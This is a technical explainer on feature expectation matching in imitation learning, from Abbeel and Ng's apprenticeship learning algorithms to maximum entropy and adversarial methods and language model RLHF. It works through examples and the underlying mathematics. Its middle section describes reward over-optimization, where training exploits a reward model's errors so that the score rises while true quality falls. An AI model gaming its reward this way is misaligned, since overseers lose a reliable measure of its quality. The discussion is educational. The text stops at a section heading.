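# Feature expectation matching: from apprenticeship learning to language model alignment

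## What does it mean to match an expert's features instead of maximizing a reward?

Feature expectation matching is a method of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from an expert's examples. The designer picks some measurable properties of the behaviour, computes their averages over the examples, and trains the system until its own behaviour has the same averages, without having to write down what makes the behaviour good.

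The method comes from control and robotics. Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with highway driving as their main example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance to pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted they could state the exact weights. Demonstrating the trade-off was easier, and they called learning from an expert's demonstrations "apprenticeship learning".

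*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out the objective behind them. Feature matching grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, but it can succeed without finding the right objective. This helps because many different objectives usually fit the same demonstrations, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out.

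### An assistant with two measurements

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a chat assistant to answer as well as an experienced support agent does. The developer measures two features of every answer: length, which is the number of words divided by 1,000 and capped at 1, and politeness, which is rated from 0 to 1. Over a few hundred recorded answers, the agent averages 120 words and a politeness of 0.70, so the pair of feature averages is (0.12, 0.70).

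One option is to build a score and maximize it. Suppose the developer notices that customers tend to rate longer and more polite answers higher, and chooses the score 0.3 × length + 0.7 × politeness. The human agent scores about 0.53. The best possible score is 1, which an assistant reaches by answering every message with a thousand very polite words. If the score is right, that is a large improvement. But suppose customers actually dislike long answers, and the real value of an answer is −0.5 × length + 0.5 × politeness. By this measure, the agent scores 0.29 and the assistant scores 0.

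The developer can instead train the assistant until its averages are also (0.12, 0.70). Its real value is then 0.29, the same as the agent's. The developer doesn't need to know the sign of the weight on length, because the two values would be equal under any pair of weights. However, the assistant stays at the agent's level even where the developer's score was right and a better assistant was available.

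A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the assistant, which gives a probability to each possible answer to a question. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The true reward is the real value, which nobody observes, as opposed to any score that a developer constructs. Demonstrations are recorded samples of the expert's behaviour, whether the expert is a person or another model. A feature map φ turns a situation or an answer into a list of numbers, in this case two. The feature expectations μ(π) are the averages of those numbers under the policy π.

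Abbeel and Ng wrote all this for behaviour that unfolds over time. A system in state s₀ acts, lands in s₁, acts again, and so on. A discount factor γ, somewhat below 1, makes later moments count for less:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the true reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(s), then a policy π with feature expectations μ(π) has expected total reward w·μ(π), because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Two policies with equal μ therefore have the same expected true reward for any w. Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this identity and proved a guarantee for it that allows for approximate matches and for averages estimated from a limited number of demonstrations.

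The identity concerns averages, which can hide differences between prompts. Suppose that half the questions are factual and half ask for detailed instructions, and that the agent writes 20 words for the first kind and 220 for the second. An assistant that writes 120 words every time has the same mean length. It satisfies average matching over all prompts together, but not per-prompt matching, which requires equality for each prompt separately. Average matching is still enough if each extra word lowers the reward by the same amount on every prompt, but not if length raises the reward for instructions and lowers it for factual answers. The developer could then add features that depend on the question as well as the answer, but would have more averages to estimate.

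A harder problem is that 120 words of polite gibberish could also match the two averages. If the true reward depended only on length and politeness, the gibberish would be as good as the agent's answers. That assumption is absurd, and a match is useful only to the extent that the features capture what makes an answer good.

### Text generation as a decision process

Abbeel and Ng worked with Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of acting over time. Each one has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. Text fits this model in two ways.

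The first goes token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. Transitions are therefore deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The reward is typically zero at every step until the response ends, when the model receives a single number. In multi-turn conversations, a user or a tool also adds text that the model did not choose, so transitions are no longer deterministic (*SeeUPO*, 2026).

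The second view treats the whole response as one action. The model sees a prompt x, picks a response y, receives a reward r(x, y), and the episode is over. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, and according to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) most classical work on training from human preferences adopts it. There are no transitions to model and usually no discounting, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains. The feature expectations shrink to

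μ(π) = E[φ(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π.

The token and response views describe the same model, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They also give the same μ if the features are zero until the last token and γ is 1. The token view suits next-token training, deciding which part of a response deserves credit for its score, and applying results from control theory. The response view suits properties that only a finished answer has, such as its total length or whether it solved the problem. Most reward scores are of this kind.

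### How developers train language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to give high probability to each token of those responses, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert puts the SFT data at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and at about a million for the later and fully open Tülu 3. SFT is behavioural cloning, and it needs no reward or list of features. In the support example, the assistant would pick up the agent's brevity and manners only as a by-product of predicting the agent's words. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the limits of SFT include the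 cost of good demonstrations and the difficulty of expressing qualities like tone or harmlessness as a single correct response. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds on such comparisons. Annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Liu and colleagues write the score as η·φ(x, y), where φ is the network's internal summary of the prompt x and response y, and η is a list of weights. This has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's reward, with 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The resemblance is only partial because developers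 usually train the whole network at once, which changes the features along with the weights.

The developer then trains the policy to score well without drifting far from a reference model π₀, typically the SFT model. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. This is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales. A response whose reward is higher by β thus gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative odds. A large β leaves the model nearly where it started, and a small one lets the reward take over. The penalty has become less common with verifiable-reward training (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test supplies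 the reward; many codebases for reasoning models switch it off, Lambert reports.

Developers can't list every possible response, so in practice they approximate the solution with policy-gradient training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The update follows the average of (r − b)·∇log π(y | x), where b is a baseline that reduces noise. One simple baseline for a response is the mean score of the others. With four responses scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the last has a baseline of 0.4, so its r − b is +0.4, while the first has a baseline of 0.6, so its r − b is −0.4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the dominant algorithm, also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it generates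 itself, whereas SFT uses someone else's.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each response, but that number need not come from a reward model. To reduce the squared distance between μ(π) and the expert's averages μ_E, one can use (μ_E − μ(π))·φ(x, y) as the reward. Suppose the assistant currently averages (0.30, 0.60) and the expert averages (0.12, 0.70). The weights are then −0.18 on length and +0.10 on politeness, so the assistant learns to be briefer and more polite. The weights shrink to zero as the assistant's averages approach the expert's, whereas a fixed reward with the same initial weights would keep favoring shorter, more polite responses even after the averages matched.

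Maximizing a reward can lead to over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. In the support example, suppose training starts from the agent's averages and first raises politeness to 1. The developer's score rises from 0.53 to 0.74, and the real value rises from 0.29 to 0.44. After that, training can raise the score only by changing length, which brings the score to 1 and the real value down to 0. Real reward models have errors that are harder to see, and optimization tends to exploit them. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly verbose outputs that score well but that people judge poorly.

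Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose and then declined. When they picked the best of n samples, the gold score followed d(A − B·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and A and B are fitted constants. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(A − B·log d). In their setup, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given d, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

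Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. The attainable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no reliable gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 40 percent. The law closely fit their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

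A flawed proxy does not always produce the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly. Whether the rise and fall occurs depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimization selects.

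Feature matching looks attractive here because it provides a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. But its guarantee was proved for a different setting. Abbeel and Ng assumed a finite decision process, a known list of features, a true reward that is a weighted sum of those features with bounded weights, and a reinforcement learning routine that finds the best policy for any such reward. They tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, and on a driving simulator with 15. Text is easier than driving in that the transitions are known exactly, but it is harder in most other respects. Nobody has a list of the features that make an answer good, a weighted sum may be the wrong form even with such a list, and policy-gradient training improves a language model without guaranteeing the best one. Researchers have still begun to match features in language models, from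 a couple of named properties to thousands of network activations. Which of the theorem's assumptions still hold there, and how much of the guarantee remains where they do not?

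## What did Abbeel and Ng prove, and how does their algorithm work?

Training rarely produces an exact match of feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng needed a guarantee for near matches. Let w* be the unknown true weights, so that a state s has true reward R*(s) = w*·φ(s) and a policy π has expected total reward V(π) = w*·μ(π). Now take a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E:

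|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε

Here ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of the vectors' lengths. The second holds because the absolute values of the weights are assumed to add up to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1.

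If the support agent averages 0.12 for length and 0.70 for politeness, and an assistant averages 0.15 and 0.66, the distance between the two points is 0.05. Under the true weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the assistant's value is 0.035 below the agent's, and the bound for a weight vector with that norm is 0.0354. The shortfall is close to the bound because the assistant's replies are both longer and less polite than the agent's, which is nearly the direction that the true reward penalizes most.

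The argument uses only the size of w*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason to match features instead of trying to recover the reward. Its condition is stricter than the original because it requires feature expectations to be close from every starting state, whereas Abbeel and Ng average over a distribution of starting states. For an assistant, this is the difference between matching on every prompt and matching on average across prompts.

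Because the inequality bounds an absolute value, a matched apprentice can perform at most ε worse than the expert and at most ε better. Syed and Schapire later tried to remove the upper limit in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

### Turning matching into reward maximization

What remains is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E. Nobody can set feature expectations directly, because they result from everything the policy does. But reinforcement learning does provide ways to maximize a given reward, and Abbeel and Ng reduce the matching problem to a series of such maximizations. Their first algorithm, the max-margin version, works as follows:

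1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the collection, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it produces a reward that would explain why the expert behaves differently from all the policies in the collection. Each policy is a point in feature space, and the step finds the flat boundary that separates the expert's point from all the others by the largest gap. Training a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, involves solving the same problem, so any SVM solver works. Once the margin has dropped to ε, no weights of length 1 or less let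 the expert beat every policy in the collection by more than ε, so some weighted average of the collected points must lie within ε of μ_E.

The projection version needs no such solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, a weighted average of the points found so far, and uses the difference μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. After finding the best policy for that reward, it moves μ̄ in a straight line towards the new policy's point and stops where the line is closest to μ_E. The squared-distance reward for language models uses the same weights, but with the current model's feature expectations in place of μ̄. The language model would take only a small training step on that reward before the weights change, whereas Abbeel and Ng solve the whole reinforcement learning problem before each update.

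### Three policies and an expert

Consider a hypothetical robot that makes one trip a day. It can stay at home, go to site A or go to site B, and two features record whether it visited A and whether it visited B. The three policies have feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert goes to A on 60 percent of days and to B on the rest, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.4). If the projection version starts from staying at home, it proceeds like this:

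| Round | Reward weights | Best policy | New average μ̄ | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Stay at home | (0, 0) | 0.721 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | Go to A | (0.6, 0) | 0.400 |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | Go to B | (0.424, 0.294) | 0.206 |
| 3 | (0.176, 0.106) | Go to A | (0.521, 0.245) | 0.175 |
| 4 | (0.079, 0.155) | Go to B | (0.474, 0.313) | 0.154 |

In round 1 the weights favour A, so the best policy always goes to A. The average moves to (0.6, 0), the point nearest the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This matches the expert's visits to A but includes none to B, so round 2 rewards only B. The average converges to (0.6, 0.4), a mixture that goes to A 60 percent of the time and to B 40 percent.

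The first two rounds remove most of the distance and later ones remove little, because the average still includes the starting policy. Staying at home has a 21 percent share after round 4, and each further round shrinks that share without eliminating it. The max-margin version does better here because by the end of round 2 it has collected all three points, finds that a 60–40 average of A and B matches the expert exactly, and stops.

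Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, explained the slowdown by showing that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimization technique from 1956. This method converges fast when its target lies in the interior of the attainable set but can be slow when the target lies on the boundary. The robot's expert lies on the boundary, on the edge between A and B, as does any expert who is optimal for some reward other than zero everywhere. Zahavy and colleagues proposed a variant with "away steps", which can reduce the weight on a policy that turned out to be useless. In the robot example, an away step in round 3 would drop staying at home altogether and cut the distance from 0.206 to 0.014, and the next step would land on the expert. They tested both versions on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, and the one with away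 steps did clearly better in each.

The robot example also shows why matching can be safer than recovering a reward and maximizing it. A reward of 0.5 for a visit to either site fits the expert perfectly, because no policy earns more under that reward. But always going to B is also optimal under it. If only visits to A have any real value, the expert and the 60–40 mixture each earn 0.6 a day, while a robot that always goes to B earns nothing. The expert is then far from optimal, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies because it compares the apprentice with the expert, however good the expert is.

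### Mixtures of policies

To play a mixture, the learner tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode, picks one policy and follows it to the end. The timing of the toss makes no difference with one trip a day, but it does on a highway. Suppose one policy keeps to the left lane and another to the right. If the learner tosses the coin once per drive, it stays in one lane for the whole drive, and the feature expectations are exactly the weighted average of the two policies'. If it tosses the coin ten times a second, the car swerves between the lanes and gets into situations that neither policy would ever lead to, so the averaging formula no longer holds.

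A mixture is awkward to deploy, but Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that a single policy can earn the same expected reward without an initial coin toss. In each state, this policy averages the component policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to a component that has a larger share of the mixture and visits that state more often. For text, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the equivalent policy is a single model that averages the component models' next-token probabilities, giving more weight to a component that was more likely to have written the text so far.

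Abbeel and Ng also describe an alternative to mixing, in which the designer inspects the collected policies and picks one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the expert, because the best member of a group is never below the group's average. With k features, the designer has to examine at most k + 1 policies. Which policy is good depends on the true weights, and the designer has to judge that, because the proof only guarantees that a good one exists. If only A matters, for example, the robot's collection contains one policy that earns 1 a day and two that earn nothing.

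### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Theorem 1 bounds the number of rounds. In each round the solver returns the best policy for the current weights, so that policy scores at least as well under them as the expert does. Its point therefore lies at least as far along the direction from μ̄ to μ_E as the expert's own point, and moving towards it has to shorten the distance. Abbeel and Ng show that as long as the distance exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most

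√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

where k is the number of features. The distance can't start above √k/(1 − γ), so both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the bound, and halving the tolerance slightly more than quadruples it. The number of states does not appear, though a larger state space makes each round's reinforcement learning problem harder to solve. By treating the projection version as Frank–Wolfe, Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm, and with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). The speed of that variant depends on the shape of the attainable set, which the designer seldom knows.

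These worst-case figures can be very pessimistic. For the one-trip robot and a tolerance of 0.1, the factor above is 0.9975, which guarantees an improvement of 0.25% per round. At that rate the algorithm could need about 1,060 rounds, but the projection version reaches the tolerance in 11.

Theorem 1 takes μ_E as given. In practice the learner estimates it from m recorded demonstrations, and Theorem 2 concerns how large m has to be. The proof gives half of the tolerance to the algorithm and half to the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, limits the error for each feature, and adding up the failure probabilities covers all k features at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the expert if

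m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With two features, single-step episodes, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this bound gives about 1,750 demonstrations. With 64 features and the same tolerance per step, it gives about 100,000, and the thousands of features in a language model's activations would require far more. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states either, so the learner need not see the expert in every situation.

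Abbeel and Ng also bound the apprentice's loss when the features capture only part of the reward. Suppose R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part the features miss. The apprentice then does worse than the expert by an additional amount of at most O(‖e‖∞), where ‖e‖∞ is the largest size of e(s) in any state. They call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate when ‖e‖∞ is small. The constant in the bound is 2/(1 − γ), because e(s) can raise the expert's total and lower the apprentice's at every step. Averaged per step, the additional loss is up to 2‖e‖∞. The maximum also covers states that the expert never visits. For an assistant judged on length and politeness, these include polite gibberish, where e(s) is about as large as it can be, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

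### What the theorems assume

On top of a finite decision process, known features, a weighted-sum reward with bounded weights and a perfect solver, the two theorems require the following:

- The learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator of the process.
- Each feature takes values between 0 and 1.
- The learner can reproduce the expert's feature expectations, by mixing policies if necessary.
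- The demonstrations are independent samples of the expert, with starting states from the same distribution as the learner's, and each runs long enough that the missing tail hardly matters.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that the bound on the weights involves an implicit assumption about units. Suppose the developer of the support assistant measured length in units of 100,000 words instead of 1,000. The true weight on length would then be −50 instead of −0.5, and a mismatch of 0.05 on that feature would amount to 5,000 words. An exact match stays exact in any units. For an approximate match, the gap is at most ‖w*‖₂·ε, so a designer who doesn't know the size of w* doesn't know how small to make ε.

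Neu and Szepesvári also tested this on 10-by-10 grids with five random features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They measured the squared difference between the learned action probabilities and the expert's. The max-margin version had an average error of 0.047 with the original features. The error rose to 0.070 when they replaced the features with random linear combinations of them, even though the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, and to 0.247 when they added noise to the features. The error of their own gradient method stayed below 0.02 in all three cases. But this measures how well each method copies the expert's actions, which Abbeel and Ng did not guarantee, and two policies can act differently and earn the same reward. So the experiment shows that the max-margin version is sensitive to the choice of features, but not how much reward is lost as a result.

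The proof relies on a perfect solver in every round. If the robot's solver never found the policy of going to B, the average would stay at (0.6, 0) and the distance would remain 0.4. Abbeel and Ng state that an approximate solver presents no special difficulty. Ambainis and Lim (2025) work out one such case in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*. If the solver's policy is always within ε_RL of the best achievable score, the ε² in the bound on the number of rounds becomes ε² − ε_RL. The bound therefore grows without limit as the tolerance ε approaches the square root of the solver's error. A solver with an error of 0.01 can support a tolerance no finer than roughly 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires an error of about 0.0025. The solver also has to be this accurate for every reward the algorithm produces, including strange ones that no designer would have written.

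An apprentice may also lack some of the expert's abilities. Suppose the robot's expert has a faster vehicle and often visits both sites in one day, with averages of (0.8, 0.6). The closest the robot can get is (0.6, 0.4), a distance of 0.283, so the algorithm never reaches a smaller tolerance than that. Even an apprentice with all the expert's abilities can face a milder form of this problem, because averages estimated from a few demonstrations may not match those of any policy. For example, a driver might have recorded a demonstration in unusually light traffic. Abbeel and Ng handle this in the longer version of their proof by aiming for a small ball around the estimate, while Zahavy and colleagues look for the nearest attainable point.

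### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment satisfies nearly all of these conditions by design. They divide the 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells. The learner chooses one of four directions, but 30 percent of the time the action fails and the learner moves randomly. Each region has no reward with probability 0.9 and a random positive reward otherwise, scaled so that the rewards add up to 1. Each region also has its own feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, so the true reward is a weighted sum of the 64 features. The expert follows the optimal policy, and γ is 0.99.

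When μ_E was known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, with the projection version slightly faster. But Neu and Szepesvári later found that the projection version was less reliable and needed more data than the other version on their own problems.

The next test varied the number of demonstrations on a logarithmic scale up to 100,000, and compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin and projection approach with three simpler ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The second chose actions in each region with the same frequencies as the expert had there, and the third always took the expert's most common action in the region. Abbeel and Ng's approach came close to the expert's reward after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than any baseline needed. The first baseline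 did poorly with few demonstrations because the grid has 16,384 cells, and most of them had no expert action to copy. The two region-based baselines did better at first but never matched the expert's reward, since one rule per region is too coarse to describe the expert's policy. When Abbeel and Ng told their algorithm which regions had any reward, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

The comparison favours apprenticeship learning because its solver had the grid's transition probabilities, which the baselines did not use, and its features were the ones that defined the reward. The baselines were also weak, as none could generalize from one cell to a similar one elsewhere. The result still supports the central point of Theorem 2, that learning 64 averages takes much less data than learning what to do in 16,384 cells.

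The driving experiment has no known reward. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and chooses among three lanes and the verge on either side. Because its speed is fixed, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features give the car's lateral position, and the other ten give the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. Abbeel and Ng then inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The table gives the share of time that the human driver and the apprentice spent in collisions and in two of the lanes, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

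| Style | Collisions (driver / apprentice) | Middle lane (driver / apprentice) | Right lane (driver / apprentice) | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
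| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the apprentice qualitatively reproduced each style. The collision weights also make intuitive sense, although the theory does not guarantee anything about them. The weights are positive for the two styles that seek out crashes, negative for the two that avoid them, and near zero for the driver who ignores other cars.

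The apprentices matched some driving styles more closely than others. The nasty apprentice spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than its teacher and hit slightly more cars. If the reward depended only on being in the middle lane, the apprentice's reward would be 0.147 lower per moment than its teacher's. For the nice driver, the largest difference on any reported feature was 0.042. Some of the remaining differences come from the short recordings. In the last style, driver and apprentice both stayed in the middle lane the whole time and had no other choice to make, so the difference between their collision rates, 0.060 and 0.054, reflects the traffic each happened to meet.

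Abbeel and Ng's theorems cover the mixture policy, but neither experiment reports the reward it would earn. Nobody wrote down a true reward for driving, so the driving policies can't be scored against the expert. The gridworld has a true reward, but Abbeel and Ng report the score of the best policy in the collection. That score is never lower than the mixture's, and identifying the best policy requires knowing the true reward.

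## How did matching a fixed list of features become a contest with a discriminator?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers any policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, and usually many policies do. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in 100, 200 or 300 words, and the human agent averages 150. The assistant can match this average by writing 100 words half the time and 200 the other half, or 100 words three-quarters of the time and 300 the rest. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between the two. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected to this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also objected to a similar ambiguity in the rewards, since many rewards make the expert optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere.

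### The most spread-out match

They solved this by choosing the match with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most even distribution that fits the known facts. Any other choice would favour some behaviours without support from the averages.

Let τ be a complete trajectory, which for text is a finished response, and let φ(τ) be its total features. The problem is to maximize the entropy

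−Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here w for the feature averages and λ for the total probability, and sets the derivative for each p(τ) to zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers w act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

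The right w makes the demonstrations most likely. Their average log-probability is w·μ_E − log Z(w), and the gradient of log Z(w) is the average of φ under p. The gradient of the average log-probability is therefore the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. It is zero exactly when they match, so fitting this model to the demonstrations and matching their features are the same problem.

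In the example, w starts at 0 and the three lengths are equally likely, for an average of 200 words. With length in thousands of words, the gradient is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so w falls and short answers become more likely. It settles at about −8.3, where the assistant writes 100 words 61.6 percent of the time, 200 words 26.8 percent and 300 words 11.6 percent. These weights must stay nonzero at a match, because without them maximizing entropy would return the assistant to an even split, whereas the weights of the squared-distance reward shrink to zero.

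The exponential form gives every trajectory some probability, so it can account for an expert's occasional mistakes as noise. But it can only get close to the behavior of an expert who never does certain things, not match it exactly. For example, the robot's expert always visits site A or site B, so the weights on both sites would have to grow without limit to rule out staying at home.

Plain maximum entropy works badly for text. Nearly all strings of 120 words are nonsense, so the most even distribution with the agent's averages would put almost all its probability on nonsense. But maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, and a developer can replace the uniform distribution with a reference model π₀. The same derivation then gives p(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp(w·φ(x, y)), which is also the exact solution of KL-penalized training with the reward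 w·φ and β = 1. Feature matching gets the weights w from the expert's averages, while KL-penalized training gets them from people's comparisons of answers.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. When the model was given only the start and destination, its most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route shared 72.4 percent, and the route predicted by a max-margin method shared 75.3 percent.

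The closest competitor, at 77.7 percent, used weights from a model that chooses between actions one at a time. Such a model can favour a route because few others branch off from it. If three routes are equally good and two of them share a first turn, it gives those two 25 percent each and the third 50 percent, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. The difference was clearer in the probabilities the two models gave to the routes drivers actually took, where the geometric mean was nearly three times higher under maximum entropy. These results show that maximum entropy predicts drivers well, but they don't test Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, since nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

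### When the environment is random

The exponential formula assumes that the learner can choose any trajectory. If transitions are random, the learner can choose only its actions. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Weighting each trajectory by the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward gives the successful shortcut half the weight of the safe path, and the failed one almost none. Without discounting, the model would predict that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time, although the shortcut's average reward is −49.5.

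Maximum causal entropy corrects this. It adds up the entropy of the learner's choice at each step, given the current state, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. An action's probability then depends on the average over its possible outcomes, and the agent almost never takes the shortcut. When a language model answers a single prompt, transitions are deterministic, so the environment adds no entropy and the two versions give the same result for each prompt. They differ in conversations, where the plain version would treat a user's lucky reply as something the assistant can choose.

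### Matching as a game

Computing the gradient requires the learner's feature expectations under the current weights. Ziebart and colleagues calculate these by sweeping backwards and forwards through all the states, which was feasible for a network of about 300,000 road segments. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁷⁵² possible responses of 160 tokens, which is too many to sweep through.

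Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, avoid solving a full planning problem in every round. They describe apprenticeship learning as a game between a policy and an adversary that picks a reward from a class R:

minimize over π: the maximum over r in R of E_E[r] − E_π[r]

Here E_E is the average over the expert's behaviour and E_π is the average over the policy's. The adversary picks the reward that makes the policy fall furthest short of the expert. If the true reward is in R, the policy's real shortfall can't exceed this maximum. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) showed that many imitation algorithms fit this description, with a shortfall that grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

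Abbeel and Ng's method corresponds to the class of rewards w·φ with ‖w‖₂ at most 1. The adversary does best by pointing w from the policy's averages, μ(π), toward the expert's, μ_E, as in the squared-distance reward. The maximum is then the distance ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂.

The algorithm is short because a simple formula gives the worst-case reward. It samples from the current policy, computes that reward, takes one policy-gradient step and repeats. Ho and colleagues guarantee only that it reaches a local optimum, but on 64-by-64 grids the learned policies earned at least 98 percent as much as those from a method that finds the global optimum. Results were less consistent on a simulated highway, where the input was 610 sensor readings. The imitator of an aggressive human driver averaged 148 km/h, compared with the driver's 158, but the imitator of an evasive driver averaged only 110, compared with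 the driver's 150.

### Larger classes of rewards

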